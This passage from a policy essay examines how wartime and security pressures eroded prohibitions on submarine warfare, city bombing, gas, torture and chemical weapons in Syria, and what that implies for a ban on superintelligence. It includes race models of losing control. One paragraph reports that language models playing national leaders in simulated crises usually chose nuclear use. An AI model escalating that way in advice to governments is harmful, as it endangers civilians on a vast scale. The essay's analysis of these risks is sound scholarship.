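It is less clear whether leaders think like everyone else. Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experiments on elites and ordinary people, and in over 98% of them, changing the scenario moved both groups in the same direction. But the two groups could still have started with different levels of support. For example, learning that a strike would save 20,000 soldiers might raise support from 20% to 50% among the public and from 2% to 10% among generals, and Kertzer's comparison would count that as agreement.

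Reid Pauly's 2018 study of declassified war games suggests that the starting points do differ. Pauly found that the American officials and officers who played these Cold War games were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Some worried about their country's reputation, and players in one game cited "world revulsion". The players knew much more about nuclear war than survey respondents do, and had to argue with colleagues before acting. They also knew that it was a game and that superiors might read the record. Language models seem more likely to choose nuclear use. When Kenneth Payne of King's College London had several models play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises in 2026, they usually crossed the nuclear threshold. This matters if governments start taking a model's advice in a crisis, though it isn't evidence about human leaders.

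In the United States one person can order a nuclear strike, so a taboo that most of the population shared could still fail if voters elected a president who didn't share it. Slovic and colleagues asked their respondents about eight punitive attitudes, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Punitive attitudes explained most of the difference between the parties. Overall, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats supported the smaller strike, but among highly punitive people the figures were 46.9% and 46.7%.

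### Superintelligence in the polls

Most people tell pollsters that they would like to stop superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should build it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. That figure combines two groups, and only the second holds anything like a taboo. In Britain, a YouGov poll for ControlAI in early 2025 found that 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI both campaign for a ban, which is a reason to check the wording of their polls but not to dismiss the results.

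The bigger problem is that respondents could agree with a principle without giving anything up. Such agreement is a poor predictor of what people will want when the principle conflicts with another goal. More than two-thirds of the people in Allison and colleagues' survey strongly supported a ban on nuclear weapons, and a third still chose the nuclear strike when it was paired with a random alternative. Four-fifths of Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents said it was always wrong to target civilians, but many chose to bomb the city.

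A 2024 poll touched on competition with China. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, asked voters to choose between a careful, controlled approach to AI and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the wording made that option sound attractive, and the institute did not ask people to imagine that China was winning.

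No published experiment seems to have tested whether people are less likely to want their own country to keep a ban on superintelligence when told that a rival is ahead rather than behind. The weapons experiments give some reason to expect support to fall. Fear of losing soldiers made many people more willing to use nuclear weapons, and fear of losing to China could have a similar effect. An American superintelligence might also seem a lesser evil than a Chinese one, as the smaller nuclear strike did compared with the larger. Respondents were most comfortable with cyber weapons, perhaps because they imagine them as bloodless. They may see superintelligence the same way, since it is also software and no disaster like Hiroshima has shown people what it could do.

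The comparison is limited because in every one of these stories the country that uses the weapon controls it, and the worst that can happen to Americans is retaliation. People who believed that a superintelligence might kill its own makers could react quite differently to news of a Chinese lead. To find out whether people fear a Chinese lead or a loss of control more, an experiment would need to vary both the size of the lead and the chance of losing control, as Allison and colleagues varied the weapon and the death toll.

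## Rules of war between 1919 and 1945: submarines, bombing and gas

Survey respondents only imagine a war, but the governments that fought from 1939 had made promises about submarines, bombers and gas and had to decide whether to keep them. Within nine months of the war's start, the promises about submarines and bombing were collapsing. Yet the main European powers never used gas against one another on the battlefield, although most of them had large stocks. A theory of why prohibitions last has to explain both outcomes.

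### Forty-six states

In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant ships on sight and drowned thousands of civilians, which helped bring the United States into the war in 1917. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 was meant to prevent this from happening again by holding submarines to the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near.

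The treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 stayed in force, according to the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. A new protocol invited other countries to accept it. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* lists the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan among those that signed on 6 November 1936. Germany joined on 23 November and the Soviet Union in February 1937. By the outbreak of war, 46 states had accepted the rules. Some of them, including Switzerland, Nepal and the Holy See, had no coast and gave up nothing by accepting.

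A country with submarines gave up a great deal by obeying the rules. A submarine has no room for a captured crew, and on the surface even a small gun can sink it. Three American naval officers who attended the trial of Karl Dönitz, the commander of the German submarines, concluded that the rules made effective submarine warfare against trade impossible. But they also found, in a report condensed in the Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, that Germany began the war under orders to obey them. The submarine captain who sank the liner Athenia within hours of Britain's declaration of war was disobeying an order to spare passenger ships, and the Germans altered the submarine's log to hide what had happened.

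The orders then changed step by step. The dates below come from that report and from the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN.

| Date | German order or announcement |
|---|---|
| 21 September 1939 | Attack any ship sailing at night without lights in the English Channel, including neutrals |
| 24 September | Attack ships that use their radio when told to stop |
| 17 October | Attack all enemy merchant ships without warning |
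| 29 October | Attack passenger ships sailing under escort |
| 17 November | Attack armed passenger liners |
| 24 November | Warn neutrals that their ships are no longer safe around Britain and the French coast |
| 1 January 1940 | Attack Greek ships around Britain, and all ships in part of the Bristol Channel |
| 18 January | Sink ships without warning near enemy coasts wherever a mine could take the blame |

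Germany defended these steps as retaliation. Britain was arming its merchant ships, had told them to report submarines by radio, and announced on 1 October that it had ordered them to ram submarines if they could. The American officers thought the evidence on who had provoked whom was far from clear, though Germany plainly wanted to escape the rules.

The last order in the table exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. Germany had reason to avoid offending those four countries, and had much less to fear from Greece. It also told captains attacking neutral ships to fire only when nobody would see the torpedo's wake, and to falsify their logs so that Germany could blame mines. The rules still had enough force that Germany lied about breaking them, even though they failed to protect the ships.

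### Admiral Stark's order

The United States broke the same rules much faster. At 5:52 p.m. in Washington on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark ordered the navy to begin unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The time appears in HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of submariner Joel Holwitt's 2009 book of the same name.

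Stark, the head of the navy, had made preparations before the war. In March 1941 the General Board, the navy's senior advisory body, had rejected another admiral's recommendation for such a campaign, but Stark kept the memorandum. Wisecup (2010), in another review of *Execute Against Japan*, says Stark knew the State Department would never agree and so decided not to raise the question before the war. Stark privately made his intentions clear to the admiral commanding in the Philippines. No surviving document seems to show that the president or any other civilian leader took part in the decision.

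The rules did affect how well the navy could carry out the order. Before the war, many submarine officers believed that if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning, other navies could hunt them down as pirates. They trained cautiously, for attacks on warships. Holwitt (2009) quotes one commander who found the order "as startling as the Japanese attack". American submarines sank only 180 ships by the end of 1942, against 603 in 1944 alone, though faulty torpedoes were a bigger cause of the slow start than training. This is some support for Tannenwald's argument that a norm can make a weapon less useful by discouraging preparation. But the norm protected Japanese merchant sailors only for a time. By the end of the war, American submarines had sunk 1,113 merchant ships, and hunger was widespread in Japan.

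After abandoning the rule, the navy put no other limit in its place. In January 1943 a submarine captain, Dudley Morton, sank a transport and ordered his crew to shoot at men in the water and in lifeboats. Many of them turned out to be Indian prisoners of war. Morton's superiors did not punish him. Late that year Lieutenant Commander Slade Cutter, sickened by sinking small fishing boats with no survivors, asked his admiral whether he had to go on. The admiral told him to let his conscience be his guide, and Cutter stopped. Under the navy's official instructions, reissued in April 1944, Article 22 still bound submariners.

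After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had violated the 1936 protocol, but declined to base his sentence on the violation. The judges cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, and testimony from Admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. The protocol remained formally in force, but according to Holwitt, Nimitz also said that the United States would probably fight the same way in future wars.

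### From Rotterdam to the area-bombing directive

Governments never agreed on a binding rule about bombing cities, though lawyers from six countries drafted rules at The Hague in the winter of 1922–23. Article 22 of the draft, printed in the ICRC's *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), forbade bombing meant to terrorise civilians. Article 24 allowed attacks only on military objectives, which included arms factories and railways used by armies. Away from the front, a crew that could not hit such a target without indiscriminately bombing civilians was not allowed to attack it. But near the fighting on land, an air force could bomb a city if it reasonably believed enough troops were gathered there to justify the danger to civilians.

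On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved to declare that they would never bomb civilians or unfortified cities. His message, in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom* (1939), made each promise conditional on all opponents keeping the same rules. France's acceptance reached the American embassy that evening, according to a telegram from the ambassador, Bullitt (1939), and Britain and Germany also accepted. Within about two weeks, Poland's president accused German aircraft of methodically bombing open towns, as the Waikato Times' *Horrors of War* (1939) reported. In December, after Soviet aircraft had bombed Finland, Roosevelt tried to stigmatize such bombing in his *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians* (1939), which asked American manufacturers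 to bear it in mind before selling aircraft to the countries responsible.

In the west, both sides held back through the winter. British bombers attacked warships and dropped leaflets on German cities. On 14 May 1940, four days after invading the Netherlands, Germany bombed the centre of Rotterdam while its officers were negotiating the city's surrender. The raid killed more than 800 people, though early reports put the figure at 30,000. Dutch troops were defending the city, so Germany could have claimed that the attack fell under the Hague draft's exception for places near the front. The next day the British war cabinet allowed its bombers to attack oil plants and railways in Germany's industrial Ruhr. Ministers had been discussing this since the invasion began, and the Rotterdam raid made it easier to approve.

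Both sides then gradually stopped distinguishing between factories and the people living around them. In August German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin the following night. In September Germany began a long bombing campaign against London. A year later a British civil servant, David Butt, studied photographs taken during night raids and found that only one in three of the crews who thought they had hit their target had come within five miles of it. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry instructed Bomber Command to focus its attacks on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The next day the head of the air force explained that crews should aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. In March 1945 the United States, whose president had made the appeal of 1939, firebombed Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people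 in one night.

### Gas in Europe, Ethiopia and China

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war but allowed countries to make and store them. Britain, France and others reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first, so in practice the protocol was a promise not to use these weapons first.

Germany, Britain, Italy, France and the Soviet Union were all parties to the gas protocol. The United States and Japan had signed but not ratified it, so it did not bind them. The United States still kept to the protocol throughout the war, although it broke the submarine rules, which were binding on it, within hours of entering the war.

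Realists attribute the restraint to each side's ability to retaliate in kind. Churchill threatened in 1942 to use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and the Allies kept stocks near the front. One such stock was revealed in December 1943, when German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari and released the mustard gas it was secretly carrying. Germany had a far deadlier weapon in the nerve agent tabun, which the Allies lacked, but a German chemist told Hitler that the Allies probably had it too. Moral horror at gas can hardly explain Germany's restraint, since its government was murdering Jews in gas chambers.

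Countries did use gas against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia from December 1935, first dropping it in bombs and later spraying it from aircraft, although both countries were parties to the protocol. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions on Italy over the invasion, but they excluded oil, and members lifted them after Italy won. Japan used gas many times in China but generally avoided using it against American forces, which could have retaliated on a huge scale.

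This is strong evidence for the retaliation theory, but it leaves some cases unexplained. In the summer of 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on German troops landing on English beaches, so the fear of a German reply did not rule out using gas first in a desperate situation. The strongest case against the theory is Japan, which by 1945 had very little ability to strike back at the United States with gas. American generals discussed using gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves, where it would have been effective, but did not use it. This case does not refute the theory, because the war ended before they had to decide whether to use gas in a full invasion, and Japan could still have retaliated against Chinese civilians.

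### Legro's test

Perhaps governments kept the gas rule because it was a stronger norm than the other two. The American political scientist Jeffrey Legro tested this idea in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997). To avoid calling a norm strong merely because states obeyed it, he judged each one by three features that were observable before the war. Specificity is how clearly a rule defines what is forbidden. Durability is how long it has lasted and how well it has survived challenges. Concordance is how widely governments accept it in their treaties and diplomacy.

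By these measures the submarine rules were the most robust, the gas rule came next and the limits on bombing were the weakest. If robust norms restrain states best, states should have broken the submarine rules least. Bombing fits this prediction reasonably well, since states abandoned a vague rule that nobody had ratified. Submarines contradict it badly, because their rules were among the first to be broken and the gas rule outlasted both of the others.

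Legro found that he could predict behaviour better from organisational culture, meaning a military service's settled beliefs about how it should fight. The German navy expected to use submarines against trade, and Dönitz had trained his crews for it. Britain's navy thought in terms of battleships and gave submarines a supporting role. It mostly kept to the rules until Germany invaded Norway in April 1940. The Royal Air Force justified its existence as an independent service by claiming that bombers could win wars. Most armies disliked gas because they associated it with the trenches and it slowed the fast-moving campaigns that officers wanted to fight.

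The British bombing campaign is the strongest evidence for this theory. Before the war, British leaders expected German bombers to kill enormous numbers of civilians, so fear of retaliation should have deterred them from bombing at least as much as it deterred them from using gas, but they bombed anyway. When the Butt report showed that crews were missing their targets, the air force chose bigger targets instead of giving up. A realist can fairly answer that Britain had almost no other way to attack Germany after France fell. That probably explains why ministers let the bombing continue, but not why the air force had so little else to offer them.

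Stark's order is the hardest case for Legro to explain. American submariners had trained to obey the rules, and the navy's own General Board had rejected unrestricted warfare only months earlier, but one admiral overruled them. Military usefulness explains the order better, because Japan was an island country that depended on imported oil and food. It also fits Germany, whose surface fleet was much too small to blockade Britain. German bombing of London is also hard for Legro to explain, since Germany had built its air force largely to support the army.

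In July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to calculate coldly whether using gas would help. He complained that attitudes to gas and to bombing cities had swapped places since the last war, and compared the change to fashions in the length of women's skirts. The chiefs advised against using gas, arguing that it would not be decisive and that Germany would reply in kind. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, grumbling that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors" at once. The threat of retaliation, military reluctance and moral opposition all discouraged the use of gas, so it is hard to say how long any one of them alone would have prevented it.

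### Retaliation in kind and a ban on building

The gas rule's success is a poor precedent for a ban on building superintelligence. If a European army had used gas, everyone would have known within days, and the victim could have retaliated from its own stocks. A government might build a superintelligence without anyone noticing, and its rivals could retaliate in kind only by building another, which would add to the danger the ban was meant to prevent. They could threaten sanctions, sabotage or air strikes on data centres, but only if they discovered the project in time.

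The ban on gas was also unusually simple. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that both sides can understand "no gas" without discussion, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. There was no equally simple limit on bombing once governments had accepted attacks on factories in cities. A ban on superintelligence would be more like the bombing rules, because the most advanced permitted system might be only slightly weaker than a forbidden one.

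Legro's finding applies better to AI, because it concerns organisations and does not depend on visible use or matching weapons. It suggests looking at what AI companies and defence ministries train, fund and promote people to do, as well as at what their governments sign. A company that openly aims at superintelligence resembles the air force that believed in the bomber more than the armies that disliked gas. A campaign that changed how engineers saw their work might restrain such a company more than a treaty would. But the engineers would still have to be able to refuse an order. American submariners had spent years learning to respect merchant ships, yet they eagerly accepted Stark's order after Pearl Harbor.

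## Prohibitions under security pressure: torture after 2001 and chemical weapons in Syria

The submarine rules of 1936 are still formally in force, although the German and American navies both abandoned them in wartime. Anyone planning a taboo on superintelligence needs to know whether such a rule still restrains governments, because some government will probably break the taboo eventually or be suspected of breaking it. Two later cases are better documented. American law and military training forbade torture until the attacks of 11 September 2001 frightened the country's leaders. The ban on using poison gas was almost ninety years old when the Syrian government, fighting for survival, fired the nerve agent sarin into the suburbs of its own capital.

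### Broken or dead

Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley, describes the stages of a norm's decline in *How Norms Die* (2014). At full strength, a norm keeps people from even considering some options, so a hungry person thinks about where to buy lunch and never about stealing it from a stall. The norm starts to weaken when people discuss an option they used to ignore. They then weigh the rule against its drawbacks, and later treat it as an obstacle and look for ways around it. The norm is dead when nobody mentions it even for show.

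Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2018), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, look instead at whether people are disputing a norm's application or its validity. A motorist who says that speed limits do not bind ambulances is disputing the rule's application, while one who says the state has no business limiting speed is disputing its validity. An earlier version of that paper argued that disputes over validity often weaken a norm if they go on for long, whereas disputes over application do not question the norm itself. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, added that disputes over application are safe only if they do not become permanent.

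A flat denial fits neither description, because a government that says it never did the thing accepts, at least in public, that the norm is valid and would have covered the case. Governments may not mean what they say, so we also have to look at whether other governments punish the violation or copy it, and whether the laws and inspectors survive it. A norm may be badly broken, but it is dead only when violators openly defend the act, others stop objecting and the practice spreads.

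### From the memos to the statute

In 1999 the United States told a United Nations committee that no exceptional circumstances could justify torture. The armed forces taught interrogators that coercion was a crime, and many interrogators took pride in getting answers without it. After the 2001 attacks the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) hired two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, who adapted a course that prepared American soldiers to withstand torture into a method of interrogation.

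The agency also wanted protection from prosecution. In a memo of 1 August 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the president, defined torture very narrowly. Physical pain counted as torture only if it matched the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". A second memo of the same date approved ten techniques for use on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. They included waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. Government lawyers also argued that the Geneva Conventions did not cover the war in Afghanistan and that the president could override the laws against torture.

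The Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its investigation into the CIA's detention programme in December 2014. It counted at least 119 prisoners, of whom at least 39 underwent what the agency called enhanced interrogation techniques. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the agency's own standards for detention. Interrogators waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times. The committee concluded that the techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence, which the CIA disputed.

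The government retreated slowly. In 2004, the Office of Legal Counsel withdrew the main memo after it leaked and photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq became public. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 forbade cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody. It also restricted the armed forces, but not the CIA, to the methods in the Army's interrogation manual. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, note that the administration also secured retroactive immunity for officials. The CIA kept using its techniques until late 2007, and in 2008 President Bush vetoed a bill that would have bound the agency to the manual.

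President Obama imposed that restriction by executive order on 22 January 2009, two days after taking office. A later president could have revoked the order with a signature, so in 2015 Congress wrote the restriction into law. The Senate approved it by 78 votes to 21.

### "We do not torture"

Throughout the programme, American officials condemned torture. "We do not torture," President Bush said in November 2005. When the Justice Department replaced its withdrawn memo, it began the new one by calling torture abhorrent, but said in a footnote that its earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees still stood. From 2006 a group of officials travelled abroad to defend the policy. The State Department continued to criticise other countries in its annual reports for some of the same practices, such as depriving prisoners of sleep.

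The phrase "enhanced interrogation" let officials agree that torture was always wrong while saying that they were doing something else. This looks like a dispute about the norm's application, but Schmidt and Sikkink think it was a covert attack on the norm's validity. A central part of the ban on torture is that it has no exceptions, so a government that creates an exception for terrorists has rejected the ban, whatever words it uses. This is a sensible correction to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction between disputes about application and disputes about validity.

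But because no senior official had argued that torture was acceptable, Obama could stop the programme without having to win that argument. The political scientist Charli Carpenter concluded in Duck of Minerva's *Death to Norms* (2012) that if open defiance damages a norm more than hypocrisy does, human rights activists may be making a mistake by pressing a government to state its policy on killing terrorism suspects. The government might respond by claiming a right to kill them.

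Others used the euphemism too. After a coup attempt in the Comoros, a small country in the Indian Ocean, the government detained suspects and subjected them to what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques".

### Public opinion and the law

American opinion moved in the opposite direction from the law. Kutz cites a poll from November 2001 in which 66% of Americans said they could not imagine supporting the torture of terrorism suspects. By 2004 only 32% thought torture was never justified, and by 2009 this had fallen to 25%. The share who thought it often or sometimes justified rose from 43% in 2004 to 50% in 2009 and 53% in 2011. When the Senate committee published its findings in 2014, a Pew survey found that 51% thought the CIA's methods had been justified and 29% did not.

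The 2001 question was worded differently, so the first drop may be smaller than it looks. Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and colleagues counted people who answered "rarely justified" as opponents and found a majority against torture throughout Bush's presidency. That is a reasonable way to measure support for a policy, but a person who would allow torture in rare cases is already weighing it. Only those who answered "never" can be said to hold a taboo, and they were a minority by 2004.

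In the thesis *Norm regress*, which led to a 2009 article of the same name, McKeown (2007) saw this as evidence that an established norm can go backwards. Scholars had mostly studied how good norms spread, and assumed that a norm was safe once a society had absorbed it. McKeown compared the Bush administration to the campaigners who had turned landmines from a military question into a humanitarian one, except that the administration had turned torture from a humanitarian question into one of national security. He warned that more torture by liberal states could bring the worldwide norm into crisis as well. Carpenter thought he relied too much on the American public's apathy as evidence, and that other governments' reactions would be a better test.

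Schmidt and Sikkink tested this using treaty records, leaked American diplomatic cables and a global index of human rights abuses. No state withdrew from the UN convention against torture, and more than forty joined after 2000. The Netherlands delayed sending troops to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years, partly because it worried about what would happen to prisoners. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for kidnapping a man who was then tortured in Egypt. The level of torture worldwide stayed about the same, and no government responded by defending torture.

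The exception was a group of about forty governments that had actively helped the CIA. Before 2001 their records on torture did not differ significantly from those of other countries, but afterwards they got worse, except in the democracies. Schmidt and Sikkink attribute much of the resistance to officials' fear that their own courts or the European Court of Human Rights might hold them responsible. This supports the drafters of the British superintelligence bill, who want prison for individuals and no exemption for the state. In the United States, where nobody from the CIA stood trial for the programme, the norm has remained weaker.

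Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that the norm is not dying, and *Contestation from Within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff 2024) likewise finds that the American challenge did not spread. Kutz allows that Obama may have revived the norm, since a norm can lie dormant. The United States never reached the last of Kutz's own stages, because officials still professed the norm while their lawyers worked round it. The fairest description is that torture in America stopped being a taboo and became merely illegal. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back "a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding", and no general horror stopped him from winning. In office he did not restore the programme, largely because the armed forces and his defence secretary objected.

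### Panic and convenience

Kutz blames what he calls the "utilitarianism of fear", in which frightened officials stopped limiting themselves to options that principle allowed and judged every option by how many American lives it might save. Once they took the threat of terrorists with nuclear or biological weapons seriously, even a tiny chance of catastrophe seemed to outweigh any prohibition. Kutz argues that the torture ban had never contained an unspoken exception for emergencies, because the armed forces and the FBI had taught it as absolute.

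Officials who saw a rival's lead as a threat to national survival could use the same reasoning to justify breaking a taboo on superintelligence, unless they feared their own system just as much.

Professional interrogators and military lawyers resisted torture most, but civilian leaders overruled them. Kutz thinks democracies should therefore give such professionals a secure role in decisions. However, professionals can change their minds too, as American submariners did in 1941.

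A norm can also give way without panic. In August 2001, 68% of Americans disapproved of Israel's policy of killing individual militants, and the American ambassador there condemned it on television. By 2014, 66% supported American drone strikes abroad. John Brennan, the main architect of the drone programme, had publicly defended the strikes as ethical. An executive order still bans assassination, but officials say killing an enemy fighter does not count as assassination. Drones had made such killing cheap and almost free of risk to Americans, and Kutz found little sign of military resistance. No later president has reversed the change as Obama reversed the policy on torture, so a system that looks useful and safe may threaten a taboo on superintelligence as much as a national emergency would.

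### 336 attacks

In August 2012 President Obama warned that using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a "red line". A year later rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed roughly 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). Obama prepared to bomb Syria and then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. On 14 September 2013 Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and owning these weapons as well as using them.

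The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, then oversaw a large disarmament programme. Its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals Syria sent abroad and all 27 declared production facilities were destroyed.

The attacks continued. From 2014 Syrian helicopters dropped barrels of chlorine, which the treaty lets countries keep for uses such as treating water but forbids as a weapon. The government had also kept some sarin or made more. Al-Bab (2025), a blog by the journalist Brian Whitaker, recounts how OPCW investigators traced two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017 to the Syrian air force. *Beyond Obama’s Red Lines* (Kasapoğlu, 2019) gives the Global Public Policy Institute's count of 336 chemical attacks during the war, about 98% of them by the forces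 of President Bashar al-Assad. The institute, based in Berlin, dated about nine-tenths of the attacks to after Ghouta. International investigators have formally assigned blame for far fewer attacks.

Foreign governments sometimes responded with force. In April 2017, after sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, and in response the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites linked to the chemical programme. Reports of gas attacks then became rare. The strikes may have helped, but Assad had also recaptured most of the rebel areas around Damascus and had less use for gas.

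The OPCW gave Syria 90 days in 2020 to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, and Syria ignored the deadline. In April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, as the Oman Observer reported. Russia, China and Iran voted against. No member had received this penalty before, according to Newsday (2026).

### What a denial is worth

Richard Price, the historian of the gas taboo, thought that even Ghouta had strengthened it. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) pointed out that the Syrian government and the rebels both denied using gas, which suggests that both thought it would disqualify them from ruling a respectable state. The public outcry and Syria's decision to join the treaty also supported his view. After five more years of attacks, Price (2019) found significant violations of the taboo but no general erosion in *Syria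 and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*.

Price's argument depends on somebody objecting when a norm is broken, because otherwise violations will become routine. The Reagan administration played down Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, and he thinks events in Syria would have gone very differently if Obama had done the same.

A realist would reply that a denial is easy to make and protected nobody. Kasapoğlu finds that Assad's commanders treated gas as an ordinary battlefield weapon, not as a last resort. They used it against people who could not retaliate in kind, as Italy had in Ethiopia. The missile strikes required little of the countries that launched them and left Assad in power. The Arab League readmitted Syria in 2023 while its OPCW suspension was still in force.

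Edwards and Cacciatori (2016), in *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, list three developments that optimists about the taboo had already had to explain away. The strikes threatened after the Ghouta attack had not happened, the Security Council had failed to agree on how to assign blame for the attack, and prosecutions looked unlikely. If optimists count none of this as evidence against the norm, it is reasonable to ask what evidence they would accept.

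Imitation by other governments would suggest that the norm was failing. Brookes (2019), in *Syria's Use of Chemical Weapons Demands Further U.S. Action*, feared that other governments would now consider such weapons acceptable. There has been some further use. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack on a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, and in 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using a choking agent in Ukraine. Russia denied both. Syria and Russia disputed the investigators' findings on Syria but did not argue that governments may use chemical weapons. Judged by whether governments openly defend violations, stay silent about them or imitate them, the norm has been damaged but is far from dead. The realists are right that it did little for the Syrians who were attacked.

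The norm may also have harmed Syrians. Michelle Bentley's *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* argues that politicians used the taboo as a strategic tool and that applying it made the crisis worse. More than 300,000 civilians died in the first ten years of the war, almost all from non-chemical weapons. Singling out gas may have made bombs and starvation seem less urgent, much as Tannenwald found that the nuclear taboo made other devastating weapons look acceptable.

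### What Assad left behind

Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors see much more. Assad's government had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but the OPCW suspects more than 100 others. In May 2026 its team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Al-Bab (2026) reports that the authorities arrested 18 suspects, and The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons* (2026) adds that several had been major generals.

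The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July 2026. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that 67 states sponsored the decision and that the council adopted it by consensus. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, according to *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). In late November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, the state news agency reported (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). The work is unfinished, and 75 undeclared cylinders have disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

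These finds confirm that Assad cheated on the treaty he had signed. Inspectors had suspected this for years because most of the gaps they had found in Syria's declaration remained unresolved, but they could not search the country without the government's consent. The new rulers want foreign recognition and an end to sanctions, and they have plainly gained from cooperating. A realist can call that a bargain, but destroying the weapons could make them respectable only because other governments still cared about the norm.

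### No second chance

The norms against torture and gas survived because they had time to recover. Courts and inspectors caught up with the violators years later, when the violators had lost office or fled. If campaigners are right about superintelligence, one violation could end human control, and the harm would be no smaller because the government responsible had felt obliged to lie about it. A taboo on superintelligence would therefore have to prevent the act itself, which the bans on torture and gas failed to do when a government was frightened or desperate.

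The argument over superintelligence also differs from the one over torture. President Trump and the companies racing to build superintelligence reject the prohibition itself, rather than claiming that their projects fall outside it. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this is a dispute about validity, and it has begun before the norm has formed. If the norm did take hold, the disputes would probably shift to application, and government lawyers might start arguing that a particular system was not a superintelligence.

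## Whether racing pays when the winner may lose control

Defenders of a taboo argue that no state gains from a superintelligence it cannot control. Realists answer that a state may build one anyway, because it fears its rival's superintelligence more than its own. Which side is right depends on how likely a loss of control is, how bad it would be compared with defeat, and what each government expects the other to do. Game theorists study such problems by working out what each combination of choices is worth to each player, then looking for stable outcomes, in which neither player would do better by changing course alone. They can use these models to work out how much governments would have to fear losing control before racing stopped making sense, but not how much governments actually fear it.

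### Skimping on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and disaster is likelier the fewer precautions the winner took. If there are two teams, neither knows its own or the other's ability, skipping precautions helps as much as skill, and each sees the other's success as no better than disaster, then each takes half the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If the two teams mind the other's success only half as much, they take every precaution. In the first case, letting both teams know each other's abilities raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. This weakens the hope that inspections would calm a race, since inspectors checking on a ban would also learn how close the rival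 was. But in this model a team that causes a disaster loses only the prize it hoped to win, so the model cannot test the claim that losing control would be far worse than losing the race.

### Race or pause

Roussel and colleagues, who wrote the 2026 paper that disputes Pethokoukis's argument, removed that limit. In their model two states each choose to race or to pause, and five quantities decide what they should do:

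- s is the chance that a state keeps control of the system if it wins. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.
- Δ is the leader's head start in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
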